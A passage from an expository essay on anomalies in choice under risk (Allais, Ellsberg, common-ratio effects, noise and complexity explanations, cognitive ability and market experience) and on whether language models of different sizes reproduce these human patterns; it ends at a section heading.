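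The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a different account in 1986, which Helzner summarises. On Levi's analysis, the Allais choices needn't violate independence, because the chooser may be unable to compare the options. Suppose she can say only that 500 million would be between 1.05 and 1.3 times as good as 100 million. At the lower end of that range A beats B and C beats D, and at the upper end both results flip. Neither option in either pair is better across the whole range, so she can decide on other grounds, such as safety. She can choose A over B because B might pay nothing. Either C or D might pay nothing, so safety doesn't settle that choice and she is free to take the bigger prize. Every utility function in her range satisfies independence, and the axiom she gives up is completeness. Her two choices alone don't show whether Levi's account or Buchak's describes her.

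Neither the square-root utilities nor any choice of r will produce Ellsberg's pattern, because Buchak's formula needs a definite probability for each colour. Ellsberg defended the pattern on separate grounds, arguing that the quality of a person's information matters in its own right, alongside how likely she thinks each outcome is. The yellow balls matter to the comparison between red and black because adding yellow to a bet on black removes the uncertainty about the odds, while adding it to a bet on red creates some. This is close to Allais's point that chances complement each other.

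As the economist Ivan Moscati notes, Ellsberg's evidence was that reasonable people held these preferences deliberately. Ellsberg's 1961 paper describes how his colleagues reacted when they learned that they had broken the axioms. Some were cheerful. Others, including the statistician Howard Raiffa, felt guilty and reconsidered. Several who had felt committed to the axioms were dismayed to find that they still wanted to break them. According to Ellsberg, that group included Savage, whom he had been reluctant to test again. If this is right, Savage stood by his answer to Ellsberg's problem even though he had corrected his answer to Allais's.

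### What a machine would inherit

Suppose an AI learned its values from people and reasons much better than they do. If people's violations of an axiom are mistakes, the AI should violate it less often the longer it reasons. When someone points out that its choices conflict with the axiom, it should revise them to fit, and do so more readily than it would to fit the axiom's opposite. The evidence from people makes this a reasonable forecast for circular preferences and for answers that change from one occasion to the next, but a much shakier one for the independence axiom.

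An AI that inherited a cautious attitude of Buchak's kind would become more precise without giving up A and D. Its choices would be transitive, wouldn't depend on the wording, and would fit a single curved r. Its caution might also be hard to recognise. A system with r(p) = p² that values money in proportion to the amount would take 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, because the gamble is worth only 0.64 × 4,000 = 2,560 to it. If it considered a thousand independent offers of this kind together, it would gamble, because the total payout would almost certainly be close to 3.2 million. That package is worth about 3.17 million to it, against 3 million for certain. Developers who watched it trade all day would see something close to an expected utility maximizer, and might be surprised by its caution in a single large decision.

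Levi's account suggests a different test, adding a small bonus to one of two options. If the AI was indifferent between them, it should now choose the one with the bonus, but if it can't compare them, it may still treat either as acceptable. On Ellsberg's account, a better forecaster will meet fewer cases where it doesn't know the odds, but will still avoid unknown odds in those cases.

Much also depends on which human judgements the AI learns from. It would learn to take A and D from people's choices, and to endorse independence from their opinions about abstract rules. If trained on both, it could keep both the rule and the choices that break it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did in almost half of their conflicts over independence.

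## How much of the pattern comes from noise or limited computation?

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects were most willing to correct themselves when they had given two different answers to the same question. At least one of those answers was probably a slip. Most of the classic experiments couldn't detect slips, because they asked each person each question only once. In problems like Allais's, slips don't cancel out across a large group, so people whose preferences satisfy every axiom can produce the pattern just by making mistakes.

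### A coherent chooser who slips

In the common-ratio problem, the high-odds choice is between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and the low-odds choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. If a woman's utility is 0 for nothing, 18 for 3,000 and 20 for 4,000, then in the high-odds choice the 3,000 option has an expected utility of 18 and the 4,000 option 16, a gap of 2. In the low-odds choice, the figures are 4.5 and 4, a gap of 0.5. She prefers the 3,000 option both times, as expected utility theory requires.

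But she doesn't always pick what she prefers. Under the logit rule, which is the softmax rule for two options, her chance of picking the safer one is

P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 62%. Dividing the probabilities by four brought the two options closer together, so she makes more mistakes. If many people like her answer both questions, and their errors are independent, their answers divide like this:

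| | Low odds: chance of 3,000 | Low odds: chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High odds: certain 3,000 | 55% | 33% |
| High odds: chance of 4,000 | 7% | 5% |

A third of them make the Allais-type pair of choices, more than four times as many as make the reverse pair. Carelessness is the only cause of this imbalance, though researchers often treat such an imbalance as proof that an anomaly isn't due to carelessness.

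The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that what we can conclude from a drop in the safer option's share depends on how we assume people make errors, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) recount in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people to state sums of money. With the numbers above, the two questions would be:

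- What certain sum is worth as much to you as an 80% chance of 4,000?
- What prize would make a 25% chance of winning it worth as much to you as a 20% chance of 4,000?

An expected utility maximizer gives the same answer to both questions, because the utility of the sum must be 0.8 × u(4,000) in each. Someone who followed Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas would answer about 2,270 to the first and 3,530 to the second. If errors push answers up and down symmetrically, a coherent person is as likely to give the higher sum to the first question as to the second.

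The team asked 900 people such questions online and found no systematic common-ratio preference. They then gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices and showed how noise could produce the common-ratio effect even in people without that preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute both halves of this argument. In the logit example, each gamble has its own error. They think it more natural to assume that the person's utility for money varies from moment to moment and that she maximizes expected utility exactly at each moment. Dividing the probabilities by four then shrinks the errors along with the gap, so she picks the safer option 88% of the time in both problems. If her errors are independent, the Allais-type pair and its mirror image each appear about 10% of the time. On this model, an ordinary choice experiment is a fair test, and its results count against expected utility theory.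 They also point out that when each gamble has its own error, a person can pick a gamble that is worse in every respect than the alternative.

Stated sums can mislead too. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of the amount, so that her correct answer to both questions is 2,560, but errors of +10 or −10 in utility are equally likely whenever she evaluates a gamble. Her answers to the first question average 2,660, because an upward error in utility moves the sum further than a downward one. In the second question, she has only a 25% chance of receiving the sum, so the same error shifts its utility four times as far, and her answers average 4,160. This coherent person appears to have a strong common-ratio preference. Large enough errors in the first question would have biased the result the other way, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that suitable errors can produce any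 pair of averages. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Their other test, which counts how often one answer exceeds the other, avoids it but depends on how the errors in the two answers are related.

### When the majority switches

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend counting a common-ratio effect in choices only when a majority prefers the safer option at high odds and a majority prefers the riskier one at low odds. They recommend this stricter test because, under the logit rule, errors can pull the safer option's share down towards 50% but not below it. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes, because the safer option's share fell from 80% to 35%.

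They applied the test to 143 experimental designs, with 14,909 observations, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann had collected from 39 articles for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022). The majority switched in the usual direction in 41% of the designs and in the opposite direction in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, switches in each direction occurred in 10% of cases.

A majority that switches is better evidence than a falling share, but it doesn't rule out noise when people's preferences differ. Suppose 70% of a group are like the woman in the example, and the other 30% strongly prefer the gamble, with a gap of 8 in its favour at high odds and 2 at low odds. The logit rule then gives the safer option 62% of the group's choices at high odds and 47% at low odds, so the majority switches even though nobody's underlying preference has changed.

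McGranaghan and colleagues allowed for much more noise, assuming only that each person has a coherent preference and acts on it at least half the time. Under that assumption, any two choice shares that differ by 50 percentage points or less are compatible with expected utility theory. This covers most published results, including Kahneman and Tversky's 45-point drop. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such a lenient test can detect hardly any violations. In 10,000 simulated experiments on a noisy chooser that followed prospect theory, the lenient test rejected expected utility 3 times, while their own test rejected it 9,727 times.

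Both teams agree that the effect depends on which prizes and odds researchers test. Earlier experiments mostly used a certain sum worth between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser that followed prospect theory without error, and it made the common-ratio pair of choices in only 10.5% of 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. So a rate of 10% in McGranaghan and colleagues' wider range of problems is about what prospect theory predicts. But the simulated chooser never made the opposite switch, which was just as common in the real data. In a follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan's team reported that choices across a wide range of prizes and odds follow regular patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory don't fit either.

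### Repeating the question against the clock

Asking the same person the same question many times separates slips from preferences more directly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of gambles, showed them each pair 11 times and recorded how long every choice took. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

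Response times help because people decide faster when one option is clearly better. A student who picks X seven times out of 11 may still not prefer it if her four choices of Y were all quick and her choices of X were slow. The team therefore inferred a preference for X only when, for every possible response time, the student had chosen X within that time at least as often as Y. When this condition holds, every model in a very broad class that fits her data assigns X the higher utility. The class includes both kinds of error discussed above. When the condition fails, the method gives no answer.

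The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers students whose preferences the method identified in both problems of a set. The first three sets scaled down the odds, as in the common-ratio problem, and the other three removed a shared outcome, as in Allais's lottery.

| Set | Preferred the riskier option when the other was certain | Preferred the riskier option when neither was certain |
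|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio 2 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio 3 | 14% | 52% |
| Shared outcome 1 | 37% | 52% |
| Shared outcome 2 | 33% | 31% |
| Shared outcome 3 | 34% | 53% |

The common-ratio effect in this experiment is far too large to be random error, and the Allais effect appears in two of the three sets. One problem offered 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs (16.8 on average), so the sums were in the range where earlier researchers had found the effect. The experiment therefore shows that the effect is real in that range, but not how far it extends.

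The team describes the results as "true preferences", but the method can't distinguish a preference from a mistake a person makes every time. Someone who always misjudges what an 80% chance is worth will look the same as someone who dislikes uncertainty.

### Noise in preference reversals

Noise could also explain why people seem more cautious when they choose between gambles than when they price them. Suppose everybody thinks a certain gamble is worth $15 and can choose between it and $13. When people state a price, their answers scatter around $15 with a standard deviation of $2, so 16% of them price the gamble below $13. When they choose, they behave as if the standard deviation were $8, and 40% take the $13. More people take the $13 than price the gamble below it, which is the usual direction of preference reversals, even though choosing and pricing differ only in the amount of error.

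If errors are symmetric, and tastes vary symmetrically and independently of the errors, the two percentages can differ but must fall on the same side of 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to their 323 earlier experiments. The percentages fell on opposite sides in 45% of the experiments, but the difference was too large to be a sampling accident in only 20% of the experiments. In the 424 newer experiments, the figures were 23% and 12%. So 80–90% of the experiments are statistically compatible with stable preferences on this test.

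That isn't strong evidence that preferences are stable, because the test has little power. With the sharper test, the team found instability in about 80% of the 84 groups, each built around one valuation question with several offers to choose from. That test uses both the choices and the stated values of each person, and assumes that preferences and errors are normally distributed.

The direction of the instability was mixed overall and varied with the type of question. When people compared a certain sum with a two-outcome gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choosing than in stating values. When the gamble had three outcomes, the tendency reversed. Comparisons between two gambles showed no tendency in either direction. The rejections depend on assuming normal distributions, and the stated values were noticeably skewed, so some of the apparent instability may come from a poor fit.

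In the model, errors are symmetric around a person's true preference. Other researchers think limited attention or imprecise mental arithmetic pushes answers in particular directions. If so, collecting more answers wouldn't remove the bias.

### Complicated sums without any risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea tested whether the patterns described by prospect theory appear even without risk. People put a dollar value on lotteries, each described as a set of boxes containing money. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random. People also valued "mirrors" of the same lotteries, which always paid the average of all the boxes. For example, if 10 of 100 boxes contain $20 and the rest are empty, the lottery offers a 10% chance of $20, and its mirror always pays $2.

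A mirror's payoff is certain, so the value people place on it can't reflect their attitude to risk, but they valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with money in a few boxes and undervalued mirrors with money in many, as if they were overweighting small probabilities. They also showed something like loss aversion when they couldn't lose money. People who showed these patterns with mirrors tended to show them with lotteries too, and Oprea concluded that complexity causes much of the behaviour that economists attribute to risk preferences.

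Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data and objected that many participants had misunderstood the task. About three-quarters had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. The others typically valued mirrors at what the mirrors paid out, but still showed prospect theory's pattern with lotteries. Oprea defended his conclusion, and the dispute was partly about whether to compare averages or medians.

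That choice matters because random answers don't average out on a scale with a top and a bottom. If 80% of people value each mirror correctly and the rest pick a number between $0 and $20 at random, the average valuation is $3.60 for a mirror worth $2 and $16.40 for one worth $18. This looks like probability weighting, though nobody is weighting probabilities, while the medians stay close to $2 and $18. This is a serious criticism of the claim that complexity explains nearly everything. But people who find a task confusing also make real decisions about insurance and pensions, so removing them from the data doesn't show that their mistakes are unimportant.

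### Saving effort

Some researchers go further and argue that these biases are a good use of a limited mind. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this approach resource-rational analysis. They look for the procedure that gives the best results after subtracting the cost of the computation:

value of a procedure = expected utility of the result − cost of computing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the prize and not adjusting far enough. Limited computation could explain why. Each further adjustment improves the price by less than the one before, and at some point the improvement isn't worth the effort. Stopping there is the best a person with those abilities can do, even though the price is still too high.

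A weakness of this approach is that researchers who can freely choose how much effort they assume a computation takes can make almost any mistake look efficient, just as almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The explanation is more convincing when one source of error predicts many results in advance or accounts for them numerically. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, attempted this by asking people how much they would pay for lotteries with different stakes. Both the size and the direction of people's departures from risk neutrality changed with the stakes. Their model attributes all of these departures to bids that adapt optimally to noise in the mind.

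In a simplified version, a woman forms only a blurred impression of a sum of money, and her best guess combines that impression with her experience that sums are usually around $20. If the blur is moderate, her guess lies 80% of the way from $20 to the true amount on a logarithmic scale, so she typically treats $100 as about $72 and $4 as about $5.50. She bids $36 for a 50% chance of $100, which looks cautious, and about $2.75 for a 50% chance of $4, which looks reckless, though she neither likes nor dislikes risk. If her impressions were half as blurred, she would bid about $45 for the first gamble, and with no blur she would bid $50.

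### If computation were cheaper

These explanations lead to different forecasts for a system that can compute more than a person. If the pattern comes only from random errors like those in the logit example, it will eventually disappear, but it may get worse first. The table shows what happens to the woman with utilities of 18 and 20 as her errors shrink.

| Amount of noise | Safer option, high odds | Safer option, low odds | Allais-type pair | Mirror image |
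|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the example | 62% | 53% | 29% | 20% |
| As in the example | 88% | 62% | 33% | 7% |
| Half | 98% | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| A quarter | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| An eighth | 100% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

With a lot of noise, the two kinds of reversal are almost balanced. As the noise falls, the mirror-image reversal disappears faster than the Allais-type one, so a tester who compared a very noisy system with a less noisy one could conclude that the second had acquired a bias, even though its preferences had been coherent all along and only its sampling had become more consistent. Reducing noise by averaging also takes a lot of computation, because a system has to combine 16 independent estimates to cut the noise to a quarter.

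More computation will make a system act more reliably on a settled preference of the kind Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found, but it won't remove the preference. A system that prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, will make those two choices nearly every time.

Oprea's account suggests that mistakes depend on how hard a problem is for the chooser. A program that can average the values in 100 boxes without error should value every mirror correctly. If its odd choices between lotteries were the same mistake, they should disappear too. They could return in harder problems, such as managing thousands of investments whose returns affect each other.

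On the resource-rational account, biases shrink as computation takes fewer resources, but a sensible system keeps any bias that would take more resources to remove than removing it would save. Omohundro's resource balance principle has the same implication. A system with more computing power may also take on larger problems and so have no more time for each decision than before. Khaw and colleagues' model implies that a bidder without noise would be risk-neutral, which the axioms don't require.

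Mirrors can help distinguish some of these cases in a machine. If a system values mirrors exactly and gives the same answers each time, but still makes the Allais-type pair of choices with lotteries, neither random error nor difficulty with averages explains those choices.

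## Do abler and more experienced people choose more coherently?

People who calculate well should show fewer anomalies if slips and limited computation cause many of them, and people who trade for a living should show fewer if losing money teaches consistency. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas, but they don't all use the same measure. Some check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, and others count how often she chooses the option with the highest average payoff, as a risk-neutral person would.

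### A score for consistency

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, directly measured how consistently people choose. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. One of the two accounts, picked at random with equal chances, paid out.

Suppose in one round a point in Y costs as much as two points in X, and a woman buys 20 in X and 40 in Y. She could have bought 40 in X and 20 in Y with a fifth of her budget left over, so she seems to prefer the bundle she chose. In another round the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 in X and 20 in Y, though she could have bought her earlier bundle with a fifth of her budget left over. No ranking of the two bundles fits both choices. Her score is 0.8 because the conflict disappears if her budgets shrink by a fifth. A person with no conflicts scores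 1.

The average score was 0.88. High earners scored 3.3 percentage points above low earners, and better-educated people scored 2.6 points above less-educated ones. Young people scored 5.1 points above old people, even though the old had decades more experience of spending money. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals, as the estimates for wealth imply that scores have a standard deviation of roughly 13 points.

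A subsample of 467 people also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.19, so each score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

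When the household member in charge of the finances had a consistency score one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth than others with similar income, education and family structure. Controlling for attitude to risk and conscientiousness barely changed the estimate. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment captures a general ability to make decisions. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It found no correlation between how consistent people were in their supermarket purchases and in their risky choices in an experiment, although consistency scores on different experimental tasks correlated moderately.

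The score also covers only part of axiom coherence. It tests for a complete and transitive ranking, which someone who makes both of Allais's choices can have. Someone who puts every point in X whatever the price, as a few participants nearly did, can have one too. When Choi and colleagues added a check for people who favoured the more expensive account, which is never sensible when both are equally likely to pay, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

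### Clever people and small gambles

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues found a clearer link with intelligence among 1,066 trainee truck drivers in the US, in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (2009). The trainees chose between a fixed lottery and a certain payment that rose step by step. It is inconsistent to choose the certain payment and then go back to the lottery when the payment is higher. Trainees in the highest quarter of IQ scores were about 25% more likely to answer consistently than those in the lowest quarter, and about 15% more likely in choices between earlier and later payments. Hardly anyone would defend switching back, so this is mostly evidence that abler people make fewer mistakes.

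The psychologist Shane Frederick, who devised the Cognitive Reflection Test, studied what people prefer as well as how reliably they choose. For *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), he gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American students, and compared those who solved none of the three puzzles with those who solved them all. The table shows the share of each group that took the gamble.

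| Certain option | Gamble | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 75% chance of winning $200 | 19% | 38% |
| Lose $100 | 75% chance of losing $200 | 54% | 31% |
| Win $100 | 3% chance of winning $7,000 | 8% | 21% |
| Lose $100 | 3% chance of losing $7,000 | 63% | 28% |

The low scorers gambled much more to avoid a loss than to win, as prospect theory predicts, and the high scorers didn't. This differs somewhat from overcoming a framing effect, because winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same outcome as in the disease problem.

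The high scorers weren't close to risk-neutral either. Most of them chose $100 for certain over a 75% chance of $200, which is worth $150 on average. On five other questions, where the certain sum was more than the gamble's average payoff, they gambled more often than the low scorers (31% against 19%). So high scores went partly with a greater taste for gambling over gains, which makes choices neither more nor less coherent. Two-thirds of the high scorers were men, and men gambled more than women among both high and low scorers, but high scorers also gambled more than low scorers within each sex.

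In *Who is “Behavioral”?*, Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012) compared pupils at one Chilean school, most of whom had spent their whole schooling there, which removes some of the differences in education. They gave 92 final-year pupils a series of choices between 250 pesos (about 40 cents) for certain and an even chance of winning a larger sum, which ranged from 400 to 1,000 pesos. They counted risk aversion over such small sums as a mistake, because winning a few cents barely changes how much a person values extra money. (Someone with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would value an even chance of $100 at $49.88, close to its average payout of $50.) Pupils with maths scores one standard deviation higher were more likely to always make the risk-neutral choice, by about half the average rate. The relationship was weaker in a second group of 81.

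Better arithmetic doesn't fully explain the abler pupils' choices, because only 5 of the 81 pupils made any error when asked to compare 250 with half of another number, the only calculation the gambles needed. Careless mistakes probably explain some of the effect, however. The gamble was better in four of the five questions given to the first group, so a pupil who answered at random would look cautious. In that group, 22 pupils gave answers that no single switching point could explain, and leaving them out tended to shrink the estimates for risk. An earlier paper from the same project, Shapiro and Benjamin's *Does Cognitive Ability Reduce Psychological Bias?*, also reported a study of Harvard undergraduates and concluded that even the most able people showed significant biases.

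### Allais's lottery outside the university

Unlike Frederick's gambles and the Chilean ones, Allais's questions test independence. Economists put them, with the sums of money changed, to 1,426 members of the Dutch panel that Choi and colleagues used.

| Sums | Share violating expected utility |
|---|---|
| Up to €5 million, hypothetical | about 50% |
| Up to €25, hypothetical | 20% |
| Up to €25, paid for real | 26% |

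In all three versions, Allais's pair of choices was more common than the reverse pair. Real money didn't reduce violations of the theory, and if anything people violated it slightly more often when they were paid. Better-educated people violated it less often when the sums were small, but education made no difference when millions were at stake. Students violated it about 15 percentage points less often than the general population in each version, so experiments on students may understate how common the pattern is.

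The researchers suggested that people make fewer mistakes with familiar amounts of money. That may be right, but the small stakes could also explain why many more people took the higher average payoff in both problems, since a certain €5 is not much to give up for a chance of €25. In that case, people chose consistently without having corrected a mistake, and they might still choose A and D if the prizes were large.

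### When people see only one version

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found evidence that ability often makes no difference. In "On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability" (2008), they gave American undergraduates many classic problems and compared students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, the university admissions test. Framing effects were about equally large in both groups, as were several other biases, including the preference for certainty that violates expected utility theory. Higher scorers did do better on some problems. For example, they were less likely to judge their chance of winning a draw by the number of winning tickets while ignoring the total number of tickets.

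Their 1998 work on the disease problem had a different result. They showed each person both wordings, and the abler students were more likely to give the same answer to both. In the 2008 experiments, each student saw only one wording. Abler students are more likely to notice that the two wordings describe the same programmes, and can then make their answers agree. But a student who sees only one wording has no reason to suspect a problem and would have to think of rewording it herself.

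A doctor usually describes a treatment to a patient only once, so the 2008 design is more relevant to many real decisions. Both groups were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population, so a broader sample might show more of a difference. But similar students did show a difference when they saw both wordings.

### Traders

People often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. In "Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?" (2003), the economist John List tested for it at a sports-card show. He gave each participant one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half of the people would swap. About 45% of the professional dealers did, but only about 23% of the ordinary visitors. Visitors who traded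 frequently behaved more like dealers.

Dealers may have become dealers because they don't get attached to things. List tested this by giving some people more trading experience in an experiment, and concluded that the experience itself reduced the effect. In 2004 he also found that experienced traders readily swapped mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't deal in, so what they had learned carried over to other goods.

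It is less clear that this carries over to other anomalies. For a 2005 paper, List and Michael Haigh gave a version of Allais's problem to students and to professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders made Allais's choices less often than the students, but some still made them. In another paper that year, Haigh and List tested whether Chicago traders take less risk when they see the result of every bet than when they see only the total for several. The traders showed this tendency more strongly than students did. The money managers Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1992 also did no better than students, though the two groups saw different bets.

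### Losing money to the experimenter

Trading for a living doesn't usually expose a person's inconsistencies one by one. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) deliberately exposed preference reversals this way, using the same kind of trades by which the Las Vegas gambler in Yudkowsky's example lost 149 points. After a few rounds, the reversals nearly vanished.

In an earlier experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985), exploitation had a weaker effect. It narrowed the gaps between people's prices but didn't make reversals less common.

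In "Rationality Spillovers" (2003), Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested whether the lesson carries over from one setting to another. Subjects made choices and set prices in two settings, and the experimenters exploited reversals in only one. Reversals became rarer in both, even though the setting without exploitation involved hypothetical environmental outcomes instead of money. People mostly changed their prices rather than their choices, which fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that the distortion was in the prices.

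Experience can also replace one anomaly with another. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer (2009) had people price bets in repeated markets. The usual reversals faded, but people began to reverse in the opposite direction, pricing the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot. Market experience can evidently move people from overpricing long shots to underpricing them.

### Bees and monkeys

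Choice anomalies don't require much intelligence. Sharoni Shafir (1994) let honeybees choose between artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how far a bee had to crawl to reach it. Some bees had circular preferences, much like the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar.

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange tokens for food. When prices changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases in a way that fits a consistent ranking. But when two traders gave the same amounts of apple equally often, the monkeys preferred the one who showed one piece and sometimes added a second over the one who showed two and sometimes took one away. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2008) attributed this preference to differences in how long the monkeys waited for their food, not to a dislike of losses.

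These experiments suggest that consistency doesn't rise steadily with intelligence, since a monkey can pass a test of consistent purchasing that many Dutch adults don't pass perfectly. But the tasks are so different that ranking species by their scores would mean little. Sohl-Dickstein's volunteers ranked animals by impression, without any choice data. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that even an animal maximizing its chances of survival may make circular choices, because the best option now depends on what it expects to find later.

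### Intelligence or exploitation?

Ability reduces slips more than it reduces other anomalies. Abler people are also less cautious over small gambles, and they show fewer framing effects when they see both versions of a problem. When people see only one wording, ability makes little difference to framing effects. The results for Allais's choices conflict. In the Dutch panel, more educated people chose more consistently when the sums were small but not when they were in the millions, and in Stanovich and West's experiments SAT scores made no difference.

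Being exploited probably reduces preference reversals more than being intelligent does. A few losing trades nearly eliminated reversals in Chu and Chu's experiment, while the correlation between reflection and consistency in the Dutch panel was 0.19. This comparison is loose, because no one has tested both effects on the same people and the same anomaly, and the experiments on exploitation were small. Exploitation also has a practical advantage over ability, because people who lose money learn that something is wrong and roughly where.

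But this only works for anomalies that somebody can profit from. A trader can repeatedly buy and sell against inconsistent prices, but would need an elaborate series of offers to exploit Allais's choices. A patient who chooses surgery because her doctor told her how many patients survive, rather than how many die, loses nothing that she could notice.

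## Do language models repeat the human anomalies, and does scale remove them?

A language model trained on human text may pick up human patterns of choice. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3 often handled classic psychology problems as well as people or better, but that small changes to a problem could make its answers much worse. The same year, Yiting Chen and colleagues reported that a later model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made more consistent economic choices than people. Researchers have since compared models of different sizes, generations and kinds of training. In one of the main comparisons, larger and newer models chose more like people than smaller and older ones did.

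### Older and newer models, smaller and larger ones

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 questions from psychology experiments. They chose three models from each of four families: a large model released in 2023 or 2024, a smaller one from the same generation, and the large model's predecessor. In the Claude family, these were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2.

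Six of the questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The team asked each question 100 times. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or the rules of probability, as human-like if it was irrational in the way most people's answers are, and otherwise as neither. The table counts the questions on which most of a model's answers were of the type shown.

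| | Older | Newer, smaller | Newer, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like on preferences (of 6) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: rational on beliefs (of 10) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

A preference question from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper has two halves. In one, you have been given $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have been given $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both halves, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, so they violated invariance despite perfect sampling consistency. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both halves every time.

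All four large models also made Ellsberg's choices in every run. The test used his two-urn version, with 50 red and 50 black balls in one urn and 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions in the other. Most people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. As with his 90-ball urn, no probabilities fit that preference, because red and black would each need less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn.

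The other preference questions gave mixed results. The table shows how often each large model gave the human-like answer.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sums as gains or losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing (judging a decision in isolation) | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
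| Ellsberg's urns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra impatience about the present | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

A zero in this table doesn't always mean the model answered rationally. On probability weighting, only GPT-4 was usually rational. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never were, and they made mistakes that people don't typically make.

Across the four families, newer models gave fewer rational answers to the preference questions than older ones, and larger models gave fewer than smaller ones. Newer models also gave more human-like answers. Larger models did too, but that increase was too small to distinguish from chance. On the belief questions, both newer and larger models gave more rational answers. The evidence on preferences is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because there were only six preference questions and most models answered a given question the same way almost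 every time. One of the six is about time, not risk.

Models that gave better answers to belief questions still made errors about probability. GPT-4 got one of the three questions about sample size wrong in all 100 runs, and Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer to the question about base rates (how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case).

Bini and colleagues found a similar split on longer tasks. They showed models a chart of a quantity that tends to drift back towards its average and asked for forecasts. Smaller models expected highs and lows to last too long, as people do, while larger models were nearly right about the next value. But the larger models made the same error when they forecast five steps ahead, and also when the researchers gave them the formula behind the series. In another task, models decided how much to invest in a stock after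 seeing a chart of its price. The larger models' investments depended more on which price movements stood out visually, a pattern earlier research had found in people.

The difference between beliefs and preferences makes some sense, because a question about probability has a correct answer, which a better calculator is more likely to find. A preference question has no correct answer, so a model can only go wrong by answering its two halves inconsistently. To avoid that, it has to notice that the halves describe the same outcomes. More able students corrected a framing effect when they could compare both wordings. The models also saw both wordings, but the prompt told them to treat each scenario as completely separate. It also asked for the choice before the explanation, so a model couldn't work anything out first.

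### Telling a model to be rational

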